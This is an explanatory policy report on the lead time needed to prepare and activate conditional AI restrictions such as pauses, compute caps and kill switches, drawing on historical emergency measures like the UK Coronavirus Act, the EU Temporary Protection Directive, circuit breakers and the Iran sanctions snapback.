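# How long it takes to build political support for conditional AI restrictions

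## What is a conditional AI restriction, and what has to be ready before it can be used?

A conditional AI restriction is a limit on artificial intelligence that governments or companies agree on in advance and that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could have a public agency test the most powerful AI models while developers are still training them. If the tests showed that a model could guide people without a scientific background through making a biological weapon, the agency could order its developer to stop the training.

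No country appears to have enacted a conditional AI restriction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a fairly complete design, which shows the parts that any such restriction needs. The condition, or *trigger*, is a finding that a model poses unacceptable risk, whether through loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, make that finding. Development of the model must then stop, and the states that sign the treaty enforce this.

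This design leaves a fifth part, the rule for lifting the restriction, mostly implicit. Presumably, work could resume once the institutes were convinced that the risk had become acceptable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that most proposed restrictions are meant to end eventually, because a broad restriction also gives up the benefits of further development. A bill that US lawmakers unveiled in September 2026 has neither a trigger nor a rule for lifting the ban. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

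The condition is probably the hardest part to write down. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also relay researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would rather work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial takes time, which delays any trigger that depends on it.

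### Training, computing power and frontier models

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing them by hand. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time, and training one uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

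The processing power this takes is known as *compute*. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion steps. Companies also use their chips for work other than training. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers (called *inference*), research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Chips used for one of these are unavailable for the others, so a rule about compute can slow capability research without restricting inference or safety research.

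Regulators focus on compute because it is physical. Large data centers show up in satellite images and electricity records. A few companies control the supply chain for advanced chips, so sellers can refuse a buyer, and inspectors can count what a buyer has. A better training method, by contrast, can spread as a file or an idea. Compute also loosely tracks what regulators care about, since models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But the *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because better algorithms may produce a high-risk system with less compute than people once expected.

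Any fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving regulators the power to revise its threshold quickly, using broad capability tests. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set initial thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. In the treaty design above, compute only determines which models need testing, and the test results determine what happens to them.

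### Pause, compute cap, pacing, shutdown

A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable models, while existing models stay in use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for building more capable models. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

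A *compute cap* limits the computing power that a developer may use to train or run a system. Work below the limit can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement for a worldwide halt, gives the main objection to relying on a cap alone, which is that capabilities also grow through better algorithms, and a cap doesn't limit those.

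*Pacing* means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping it. (The AI Futures Project uses the word more loosely and counts a pause as one way to pace.) Its proposals include these:

- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research;
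- a ceiling on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

Shutting down a single model is much narrower, since every other developer keeps working. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the US Secretary of Homeland Security such a power.

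How long a restriction takes to prepare depends partly on the measure chosen, because the enforcer needs different information for each one. According to Gan, the enforcer must know that no compute is training or improving models under a pause, how companies classify their compute under minimum shares, which model the researchers are using under the nine-month rule, and how large the risk itself is under a risk ceiling. Nobody yet knows how to measure that risk well. The AI Futures Project similarly treats a pause as the low-effort stopgap and the risk ceiling as the best regime if a government executes it well, but one that needs more preparation.

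### What has to be ready

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development on demand, from a "Halt", the decision to stop. They favor both, but argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the switch to exist. Somebody must also be willing to use the switch, so a conditional restriction needs political support as well as machinery. Together, these require public support, a coalition, legal authority with an agency to use it, and, where rivals are involved, verification.

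Public support consists of which side people take and *salience*, the weight they give the issue compared with others. Opinion polls easily blur the two. A large majority that rarely thinks about AI puts little pressure on a legislator. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, however early experts warn them. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention a *focusing event*. It may open a *policy window*, a short period in which a previously blocked proposal can pass. If support for AI restrictions forms only in this way, it will form after harm has already occurred.

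A coalition is the set of legislators, officials, companies and campaign groups that can pass the measure and then defend it against repeal, lawsuits and neglect. One might form around the employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, who signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. People who agree on building these tools may still disagree about when to use them, and a coalition for a conditional restriction has to hold together through that disagreement.

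How much preparation a restriction needs depends on its type. An order to stop needs little beyond a legal basis and the threat of penalties, but a restriction that switches on at a measured level of danger, and off again when the danger has passed, needs an agency that can measure that danger. This difference may explain why two groups writing in August 2026 reached different conclusions. The AI Futures Project holds that the US government could already require companies to pace their work "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though it allows that some of its proposals may need Congress. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that the government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated AI research or to coordinate a response. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

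*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Within one country, auditors, whistleblowers and courts may be enough, and IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. Verification between rival countries is much harder. IFP expects that, with present tools, a reliable agreement would require intrusive steps such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Less intrusive devices, such as power meters used to infer what kind of work a data center is doing, are immature. By IFP's count, which it calls optimistic, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical problem.

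### Lead time and warning time

Whether a restriction can take effect in time depends on how three durations compare. *Preparation time* (P) runs from the first serious effort until a government could use the restriction if the trigger came. *Activation time* (A) runs from the trigger until the restriction takes effect, which includes the time for the agency to issue its order and the company to wind down its training run. Their sum is the *lead time*. *Warning time* (W) runs from the first evidence that would justify acting to the harm that the restriction should prevent.

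If people begin the work only when the evidence appears, the measure is in time only if lead time is shorter than warning time:

P + A < W

If they have finished preparing by then, only activation has to fit:

A < W

In a hypothetical case, preparation takes 24 months, activation takes 2, and evidence of the danger appears 9 months before the harm. A government that starts preparing when the evidence appears has its restriction in force after 26 months, which is 17 months too late. One that has already prepared has it in force after 2 months, with 7 to spare. A government that began preparing 20 months before the evidence appeared would also be in time, because it would have only 4 months of preparation and 2 of activation left. Faster activation would not be enough for the government that started when the evidence appeared, since even an instant order would come 15 months after the harm.

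Real cases are more complicated in at least three ways. The second inequality assumes that the trigger is met as soon as the evidence appears. If officials spend four months arguing over a test result, those months also come out of the warning time. Preparation time also depends on how much of the work can happen in parallel. Engineers can develop verification tools before any law exists, but an agency usually cannot exercise a power that the legislature has not yet granted. Finally, the evidence that begins the warning time may also shorten preparation, because legislatures can move faster when they are frightened.

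Warning time can also change, so an activation time that was short enough when the parties signed may later be too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused, where the harm to prevent is that one secretly resumes work and overtakes the other. The time a country has to respond equals the rival's catch-up time minus the delay in implementing a response, which is close to comparing warning time with activation time. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the rival starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Because both sides keep adding chips during the pause, the same rival could catch up in 5.74 months after a 24-month pause. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including compute that doubles every six months, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers.

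Policy can also lengthen the warning time. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. By the same logic, keeping AI developers a known distance below a dangerous threshold would guarantee a minimum time to react.

No published study appears to have measured lead time for AI restrictions directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closest, with estimates of how long each verification method would take to design and put in place. A method with a "medium" feasibility rating, for example, needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably deliver in a year. Methods that depend on new chips take longer, because new chips need years to become a large share of the world's computing power. The estimates are low-confidence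 and assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They therefore cover mostly engineering and leave out the time needed to win public support and assemble a coalition. Estimating the whole lead time requires combining partial evidence from earlier emergency measures, campaigns against other technologies, research on public opinion, and the short record of AI politics.

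## How fast have emergency measures worked when they were agreed in advance?

Governments and stock exchanges have prepared measures for refugee crises, pandemics, bank failures, market crashes and oil shortages, and have later used several of them. The dates of eight such measures give a rough idea of how long preparation and activation take. Activation took under three weeks in most cases, though it ranged from immediate to about two months. Preparation usually took a year or more.

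The cases differ in how much work remained when the emergency came. The US Treasury had only a memo and the British government only a draft bill, so both still needed a legislature to act. In other cases, a law was already in force and someone had to decide to use it (a *standing power*). In the rest, the law or agreement specified what would happen once the trigger occurred (an *automatic rule*).

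### Drafts: the US bank rescue and the UK coronavirus bill

In February 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work out with the Federal Reserve, the central bank, what the government could do for failing banks. According to a discussion draft from the think tank Brookings (2018), he had realized he could do little in a systemic crisis without legal authority or public money. Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote up the options in a plan they called "Break the Glass". Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts that the name referred to a fire alarm behind a pane of glass. In April the three men took the plan, which did not itself authorize any spending, to the Federal Reserve's chairman.

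The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in the week of September 14, and the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy assets that banks could not sell (Swagel, 2009). The House of Representatives first voted the bill down, which another draft history from Brookings (2018) calls "an initial setback". Congress passed the law on October 3, about 19 days after that week began (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2020). The Treasury then used the money to put capital into nearly 700 lenders. The memo probably saved officials some days of thinking, but they still had to win the vote, and they were still choosing among the options afterward.

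Some drafts wait much longer, even during a crisis. In October 2007, according to Swagel, Treasury staff developed a proposal to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. The government put a refined version into effect 17 months later, in March 2009, under a new president.

The UK's draft took longer to write. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. Afterwards, the head of the Cabinet Office's emergencies unit told a colleague that Britain should have a "'pick and mix' Pandemic Bill drafted and sitting on the stocks", according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Ministers commissioned a readiness program in February 2017, and officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A government progress review, also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023),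 shows that officials paused a separate plan for coordinating the pandemic response to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. Officials kept the bill, but a version dated January 21, 2020, the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), still had a placeholder for a minister's name.

By March 9 officials had nearly finished turning the earlier draft into a coronavirus bill. According to *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Office paper of that date (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), departments had gone back over measures they had earlier discounted and considered what else the new virus might require. The food ministry wanted to add a food-supply data clause that officials had written for a no-deal Brexit, and the final law includes such a power. The government introduced the bill on March 19 (House of Commons Library, 2020), and it became law on March 25, after four sitting days (Institute for Government,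 *Coronavirus Act 2020*).

The law passed six days after the bill reached Parliament, 16 days after the Cabinet Office paper and 64 days after the January draft. Which figure counts as the activation time depends on when the trigger was met, and nobody had defined a trigger. The health secretary, Hancock (2020), later told Parliament that the flu bill had given the government proposals it could adapt quickly. He had an interest in defending his record, but Hammond and Sweeney's paper, written before the law passed, supports his claim.

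### Standing powers: closing the pubs, admitting refugees, releasing oil

In England, ministers already had a quicker way to close businesses and ban gatherings than the Coronavirus Act. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as amended in 2008, let them make regulations that took effect at once and lapsed unless Parliament approved them within 28 days. On March 20, 2020, the Prime Minister told cafes, pubs, bars and restaurants to close, as the law firm Birketts (2020) describes. *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Business Closure) (England) Regulations 2020* came into force at 2 p.m. the next day, and Parliament received them on March 23. Ministers did not use the Coronavirus Act to close businesses or ban gatherings, although it allowed them to do both.

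Using an existing power can be slower than passing a new law. Officials wanted to let retired health workers return to work without losing their pensions, and first considered changing the pension rules by regulation. That required a public consultation, which they could not finish by late March, so according to Hammond and Sweeney they put the change into the new bill instead. An agency's power over AI would save little time if each use required months of consultation.

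The EU's Temporary Protection Directive took far longer to agree than any of these. It lets people who flee a war in large numbers live and work in the EU without first making individual asylum claims. The wars in the former Yugoslavia prompted it. Member governments adopted a resolution on sharing refugees in 1995 and an emergency procedure in 1996, but never used either, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)303* (2000). In March 1997 the Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a fuller scheme. Governments could not agree on it, above all on how to share the burden, and the proposal lapsed in 1999. The Commission tried again in May 2000, ministers reached a political agreement a year later, and they adopted the directive on July 20, 2001, according to a timeline kept by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

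The Temporary Protection Directive then went unused for more than twenty years, including during the refugee crisis of 2015. In 2020 the Commission called for its repeal, saying it no longer fitted reality. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Ministers discussed temporary protection on February 27, the Commission proposed it on March 2, and ministers agreed on March 3 (Töttős, 2022, *The Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive for People Fleeing from Ukraine*). The decision was published on March 4, eight days after the invasion and five days after ministers first discussed it.

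The directive had settled the refugees' rights, the duration and the voting rule years before, so ministers mainly had to negotiate whom to cover. They left out many people from third countries who had been living in Ukraine and whom the Commission had wanted to include. During the Kosovo crisis, ministers had no such law. They held a special meeting on April 7, 1999, and adopted detailed conclusions on protection on May 27, which still gave only a general indication of the refugees' rights. That took 50 days, compared with eight in 2022. Part of the difference must be political will, because the 2022 vote was unanimous (Council press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Ukraine*, 2022).

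Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the previous year's oil embargo, to deal with shortages together. Members hold emergency stocks and decide jointly when to release them. They first did so in 1991, then in 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026, according to the IEA (2026). The 2026 release came after a war in the Middle East began on February 28 and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier volume. Eleven days after the war began, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest amount ever.

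Reaching that decision took 11 days, but delivery took longer. Members in Asia and Oceania could release oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March, according to a later IEA update (2026). Members could release the oil only because governments already held more than 1.2 billion barrels and had required companies to hold 600 million more. The legal power to release oil would have been useless without stored oil, just as a power to inspect data centers would be useless without inspectors.

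### Automatic rules: trading halts, Iran sanctions, abortion laws

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies' share prices, fell by 22.6 percent. The next year the financial industry adopted *circuit breakers*, which stop trading across the whole market for a set time when an index falls by a set amount, without anyone having to call a meeting. According to the stock exchange IEX, they first stopped the market on October 27, 1997, and did not do so again until 2020. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) records that the S&P 500, a broader index, fell by 7 percent on four days in March 2020, and that trading stopped each time.

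The UN's sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a partly automatic rule agreed in advance. The Security Council had imposed the sanctions between 2006 and 2010 over Iran's nuclear program, and lifted them under a deal that Iran and six powers negotiated between 2013 and 2015. Normally, any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed an attempt to restore them. Under the deal's *snapback* rule, if one of the parties reported serious noncompliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote. *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK, France and Germany made such a report on August 28, 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, at midnight GMT on September 28.

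The 30 days were a deliberate delay. The three governments said they would use them to keep talking to Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The governments also had a deadline, because the snapback provision would expire in October 2025. The rule was automatic only if the other parties accepted that the party invoking it was entitled to do so. Thirteen Council members had rejected an American attempt in 2020 as invalid, and opponents of the 2025 move cited that precedent in a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025).

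Thirteen US states had passed laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. South Dakota passed its law in 2005, and Wyoming passed one in March 2022. The Court overturned *Roe* on June 24, 2022. Bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the Court published its opinion (The 19th, 2022). The other ten states first needed an official to certify that the condition had been met. Mississippi's ban took effect ten days after certification (Our Tupelo). In Idaho, Tennessee and Texas, the laws took effect on August 25, 62 days after the decision. Their 30-day waiting period began only when the Court formally entered its judgment, weeks after the opinion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

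Even a trigger as public as a Supreme Court ruling could be disputed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a state court found that an attorney general had certified the trigger too early because he acted on the Court's opinion, while the law referred to its judgment. A judge put North Dakota's ban on hold the day before it was due to start.

### Which degree of preparation saved the most time?

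| Measure | Degree of preparation | What prompted it | Preparation | Time unused | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue law | Draft | Worsening bank crisis | About 2 months (2008) | About 5 months | About 19 days after the week of Lehman's failure began |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Draft | Flu exercise of 2016 | Up to 3 years (2017–2020) | Unclear, as drafting continued | 16 days from Cabinet Office paper, 6 from introduction |
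| UK business closures | Standing power | Older public health law | Unknown (law of 1984, amended 2008) | Up to 12 years after amendment | 1 day from announcement |
| EU temporary protection | Standing power | Wars in former Yugoslavia | 4 years 4 months (1997–2001) | 20 years 7 months | 8 days |
| IEA oil stocks | Standing power | Oil embargo of 1973 | About 1 year, plus filling the stocks | About 17 years to first use | 11 days to decision in 2026, about a month to the planned start of delivery in Europe and the Americas |
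| US circuit breakers | Automatic rule | Crash of 1987 | About 1 year | 9 years, then 22 | Immediate |
| Snapback of Iran sanctions | Automatic after a complaint | Nuclear talks with Iran | About 2 years (2013–2015) | 10 years | 30 days |
| State abortion laws | Automatic, in ten states after certification | *Roe v. Wade* | Unknown | 3 months to 17 years | 0 to 62 days where not blocked |

Governments usually acted one to two weeks faster under a power already in law than under one that was still a draft. Britain is the cleanest comparison, because the same ministers were dealing with the same virus in the same week. They used the old law to close the pubs on March 21. Under the new law, they could not have ordered the closure before March 25, even though Parliament passed the bill exceptionally quickly.

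Automatic rules were not consistently faster than standing powers. The quickest took effect immediately, but the snapback took longer than a decision under any of the three standing powers. The abortion laws were all triggered on the same day but took effect up to two months apart. Those delays came from the waiting periods and certification steps the drafters chose, so a different text would have removed most of them.

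An automatic rule mainly removes the chance that someone blocks the measure. The bank bill needed a vote in Congress, and the House rejected it before reversing itself a few days later. EU ministers had to agree to activate the directive, and they left it unused for two decades. The three European governments that wanted sanctions on Iran didn't need a majority, because the rule required opponents to win one to stop the sanctions. For AI, officials may hesitate over an ambiguous test result while a developer lobbies against a halt, so whether a restriction takes effect unless someone stops it could matter more than a week or two of speed.

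These differences are small compared with the time preparation took. The Temporary Protection Directive took about 1,600 days to go from first proposal to adoption, and it was activated eight days after the invasion. If a government had started drafting on the day of the invasion, a faster final step would have saved it almost no time.

Frightened legislatures can move quickly without advance agreement. After Lehman failed, Congress went from a memo to a $700 billion law in under three weeks. Parliament took six days to grant new powers to close businesses, when the virus was already spreading. Because the harm had begun in both cases, the new laws could only limit further damage. That is still worth doing in a pandemic, which builds up over months, but it would be little use against an AI danger whose first clear sign was also the disaster.

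### Plans that nobody used

These cases are not a fair sample, because they include only plans that were used. People rarely write histories of plans that officials discarded or never needed. The EU's 1995 resolution and 1996 emergency procedure now appear mainly in the background sections of later documents. If governments had taken the Commission's advice and repealed the directive in 2020, it would look like another failed scheme. "Break the Glass" became famous because the banks failed and its authors later held prominent posts.

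The bias probably makes activation look faster than is typical. A measure that divides governments may never be activated, so it wouldn't appear in the table as a slow case. Before Ukraine, people consulted for a study of the directive thought it nearly impossible for member states to agree on using it, which suggests that the eight days of 2022 were close to a best case. The figures for time unused are also too short, because they leave out rules that have not yet been activated. LSE (2022) lists nine states that will end their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, if federal funding for it falls below a set rate. As of July 2022, none of those rules had produced a result to measure.

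The recorded preparation times may also be underestimates, because they exclude projects that never finished. But preparation can stay useful for years, since several measures lay dormant for long periods and the directive worked after two decades without use.

Advance preparations seldom quite matched what was needed. Exercise Cygnus covered flu, and Hancock told Parliament that it was not designed to identify ways to stop a disease from spreading widely. That may be why the most drastic restrictions of 2020 were imposed under another law. The EU measure suited the eventual emergency better, perhaps because its drafters had refused to tie it to a particular region or number of refugees. A law that names today's AI training methods could miss a danger that arises some other way.

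### Where an AI restriction would differ

Most of these measures helped the people they directly affected. Refugees received a right to stay, banks received capital, and oil buyers received oil. The Coronavirus Act relaxed rules for hospitals and helped small employers with sick pay. Some taxpayers and governments bore costs, but the recipients mostly welcomed the help. An order to stop training a frontier model would instead restrict a rich company, which could hire lawyers and threaten to move.

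The IEA's record suggests that governments find it easier to release oil stocks than to get people to use less oil. Members can also agree to restrain demand, as the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* sets out, but all six of their collective actions have been stock releases. Some countries added measures of their own in 2026.

Closing England's pubs and restaurants is the nearest case to an AI pause, because ministers stopped lawful, profitable businesses by order within a day. It suggests that halting an industry need not take longer than helping one, once the power exists. But pubs could not easily hide that they were open, and the Treasury soon used powers in the Coronavirus Act to set up schemes to pay workers' wages. Owners also had reason to expect to reopen, whereas an AI developer in a race might expect to lose its lead permanently.

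Trading halts are also restrictions, but the exchanges wanted them and they normally last minutes. The abortion laws went further and banned a service outright, but their supporters already wanted the ban and were waiting for a legal obstacle to be removed. A conditional AI restriction would need votes from people who do not want a halt today and would accept one only on new evidence. Such a coalition should be easier to assemble, since nobody has to agree that AI is already too dangerous, but harder to hold together once the evidence arrives.

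The British government won some support for the Coronavirus Act by giving it an expiry date. Hammond and Sweeney planned for the Act to lapse after two years to help it pass Parliament, and the government later added a vote every six months on whether to keep it. Ministers could also suspend and revive some provisions as the pandemic came in waves. Few AI proposals specify an end so clearly, and a clear end date might make a restriction easier to enact.

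The trigger for an AI restriction would be harder to settle than most of these. Share indexes and court rulings are public, but "unacceptable risk" is closer to the EU's "mass influx" of refugees. The Commission decided that no figure for a mass influx could be set in advance, so ministers would have to judge each case. An AI law could combine the two approaches, as the snapback did. A named agency would judge whether the condition had been met, and the halt would then follow unless the legislature voted it down.

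Numbers chosen in advance also go out of date. When the circuit breakers began in 1988, the Dow was at about 2,100, and within ten years it had more than quadrupled. By then a fall of 350 points, only about 4 percent, would stop trading for half an hour. Regulators approved higher levels in 1998 to restore the original intent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. A compute threshold would probably need revising much sooner.

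The Iran case comes closest to an agreement between rivals about a dangerous technology. The restored measures include a ban on enriching uranium, which can be used in reactor fuel or, at higher purity, in bombs (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). The ban legally returned on schedule, but that did not make Iran stop. The three European governments had already complained that inspectors could no longer monitor important sites. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend its arrangement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). Countries that reimposed limits on a rival's AI development could face the same response, and would then have less information about its data centers when they most needed to check them.

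## Why have some agreed triggers not been pulled?

Agreeing on a measure in advance does not ensure that anyone will use it. EU ministers suspended the EU's deficit procedure in 2003, when France and Germany were about to face its next stage. The US Congress loosened its automatic spending cuts in 1987 and replaced them in 1990, when they were about to take roughly a third of the affected budgets. In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) took 20 weeks to declare an emergency over Ebola. The Temporary Protection Directive went unused in 2011 and 2015, though EU ministers later activated it in eight days for Ukraine. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has never entered into force. Officials later tried to repair several of these designs, so the cases give some evidence about which repairs help.

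### When the judge is also the party that would be bound

EU countries promise to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. If a country exceeds that limit, a procedure moves in stages from recommendations to a formal notice and possibly to sanctions. At each stage, the Council of national ministers has to vote on a recommendation from the European Commission. On November 25, 2003, the Commission asked ministers to find that France and Germany had done too little about their deficits, and to give both notice. The vote fell short of the required majority, and the same day ministers adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold.

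The Commission sued and won half its case, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). The judges annulled the ministers' conclusions because the rules already listed the grounds for suspending a procedure and ministers could not add their own. But they also held that a failed vote is not a decision, so there was nothing to annul, and they accepted that a procedure may stall when no majority exists. The court therefore could not make ministers apply the rule. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, a scholarly paper on the case, attributes this weakness to the ministers' lack of neutrality, since any of their countries might face the procedure later.

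The EU tried to fix this by reversing the vote, as the drafters of the Iran snapback also did. *The second death of the Stability Pact* (Gros, 2016) explains that, under the revised rules, a fine proposed by the Commission would be final unless finance ministers rejected it by a two-thirds majority. In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not acted effectively on their deficits, which legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. Portugal's fine would in principle have been about €359 million, or 0.2 percent of GDP, according to a Council decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

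The same rules let the Commission recommend cancelling a fine. It did so for both countries, and the Council agreed (European Commission, *Stability and Growth Pact*, 2016). Britain had just voted to leave the EU, and the responsible commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, told reporters that "sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public," according to DW. No country had ever paid a deficit fine by then (auf dem Brinke, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*, 2016). Reversed voting made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still waive one and had its own political concerns. An AI law that reversed the vote in the legislature would have the same weakness if the testing agency could waive the halt.

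Another fix is to have someone independent make the judgment. The US Congress tried this in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985, which set yearly limits on the federal deficit, falling to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the limit, the President had to order across-the-board cuts (a *sequester*), half of them from defense. The budget offices of the White House and Congress would make the forecasts, and the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit agency, would review them and set the size of the cuts.

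This arrangement lasted about seven months. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General, as an official of the legislative branch, could not compel the President to act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) recounts. Under the Act's fallback, a joint committee would put the cuts to Congress, but this required the vote that the mechanism was supposed to avoid. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the director of the White House budget office, who could lawfully trigger the cuts but worked for the President.

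### Vague conditions, and exact ones that people can game

The EU's Temporary Protection Directive makes temporary protection conditional on a "mass influx" but doesn't define the term. In 2011, as people crossed the Mediterranean after the Arab Spring uprisings, Italy and Malta asked for activation, but the Commission never put a proposal to ministers. *Study on the Temporary Protection Directive* (Beirens, Maas and colleagues, 2016), written for the Commission, examined why nobody had used the law. Without a definition, governments could disagree at every step of a long procedure about how many people made a mass influx, how many countries had to be affected, and whether asylum systems had to be failing already. Even if the Commission made a proposal, at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population had to vote for it, according to ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance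 of temporary protection*.

Beirens and colleagues found no clear-cut case for activation between 2001 and 2014, so the Commission may have been right not to act in 2011. But they thought that some countries had experienced a mass influx in 2015 by any reasonable measure. They proposed a list of indicators and a compulsory factual check by the EU's asylum agency, although ministers would still have had the final vote. Ministers activated the directive with the same wording in 2022, so its vagueness can't have been the whole problem. The vague wording probably gave reluctant governments an excuse not to act, but they didn't want an excuse when the refugees came from Ukraine.

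The American deficit limits were exact, but the government could meet them without lasting cuts to the deficit. Officials measured the deficit with a single forecast each August, so agencies could push payments outside the period that counted, and the government could sell assets to improve one year's figure. A developer facing a halt at a fixed test score or amount of compute could similarly keep its models just below that threshold.

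In 1990 Congress replaced its deficit targets with limits on its own decisions. It capped annual spending and required new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not to increase the deficit. These limits worked for longer than the targets had. Congress extended them in 1993 and 1997, and they lasted until 2002. One reason may be that Congress could always comply with them, whereas a recession could push the deficit above its target whatever Congress did.

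### When the cost becomes visible

Legislators can easily vote for a limit that is several years away. The original Gramm-Rudman-Hollings limits required the deficit to fall by about $36 billion a year. By 1987 this was proving difficult, so Congress raised the limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993.

The looser limits soon became a problem too. The limit for 1991 was $64 billion, but the forecast deficit was $147.3 billion. The law would have cut defense programs by 34.7 percent and other affected programs by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead negotiated a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion, and the law enacting it also replaced the old system. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* counts the 1986 cuts as the only significant use of the mechanism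 for more than 25 years.

Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the Act, later testified that nobody had meant to trigger the cuts, only to force a compromise by threatening them. By that standard, the threat succeeded in 1990, when it helped produce a large agreement. An AI restriction might work the same way if developers added safeguards early to avoid a halt. But a threat works only while people believe it, and Congress had already shown in 1987 that it would change the limits.

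A later majority can also vote to stop an automatic measure. In December 2002, a bill with wide support in both houses of Congress reset the running tally of the cost of new tax and benefit laws to zero, so that no automatic cuts would follow.

WHO's leaders had a different drawback in mind in 2014. Under the International Health Regulations, the agency's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee. Guinea asked WHO for help on March 13, 2014, and a laboratory in France confirmed Ebola eight days later, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on the outbreak in Liberia, argues that the situation already met the legal test for an emergency that month, but WHO did not declare one until August 8.

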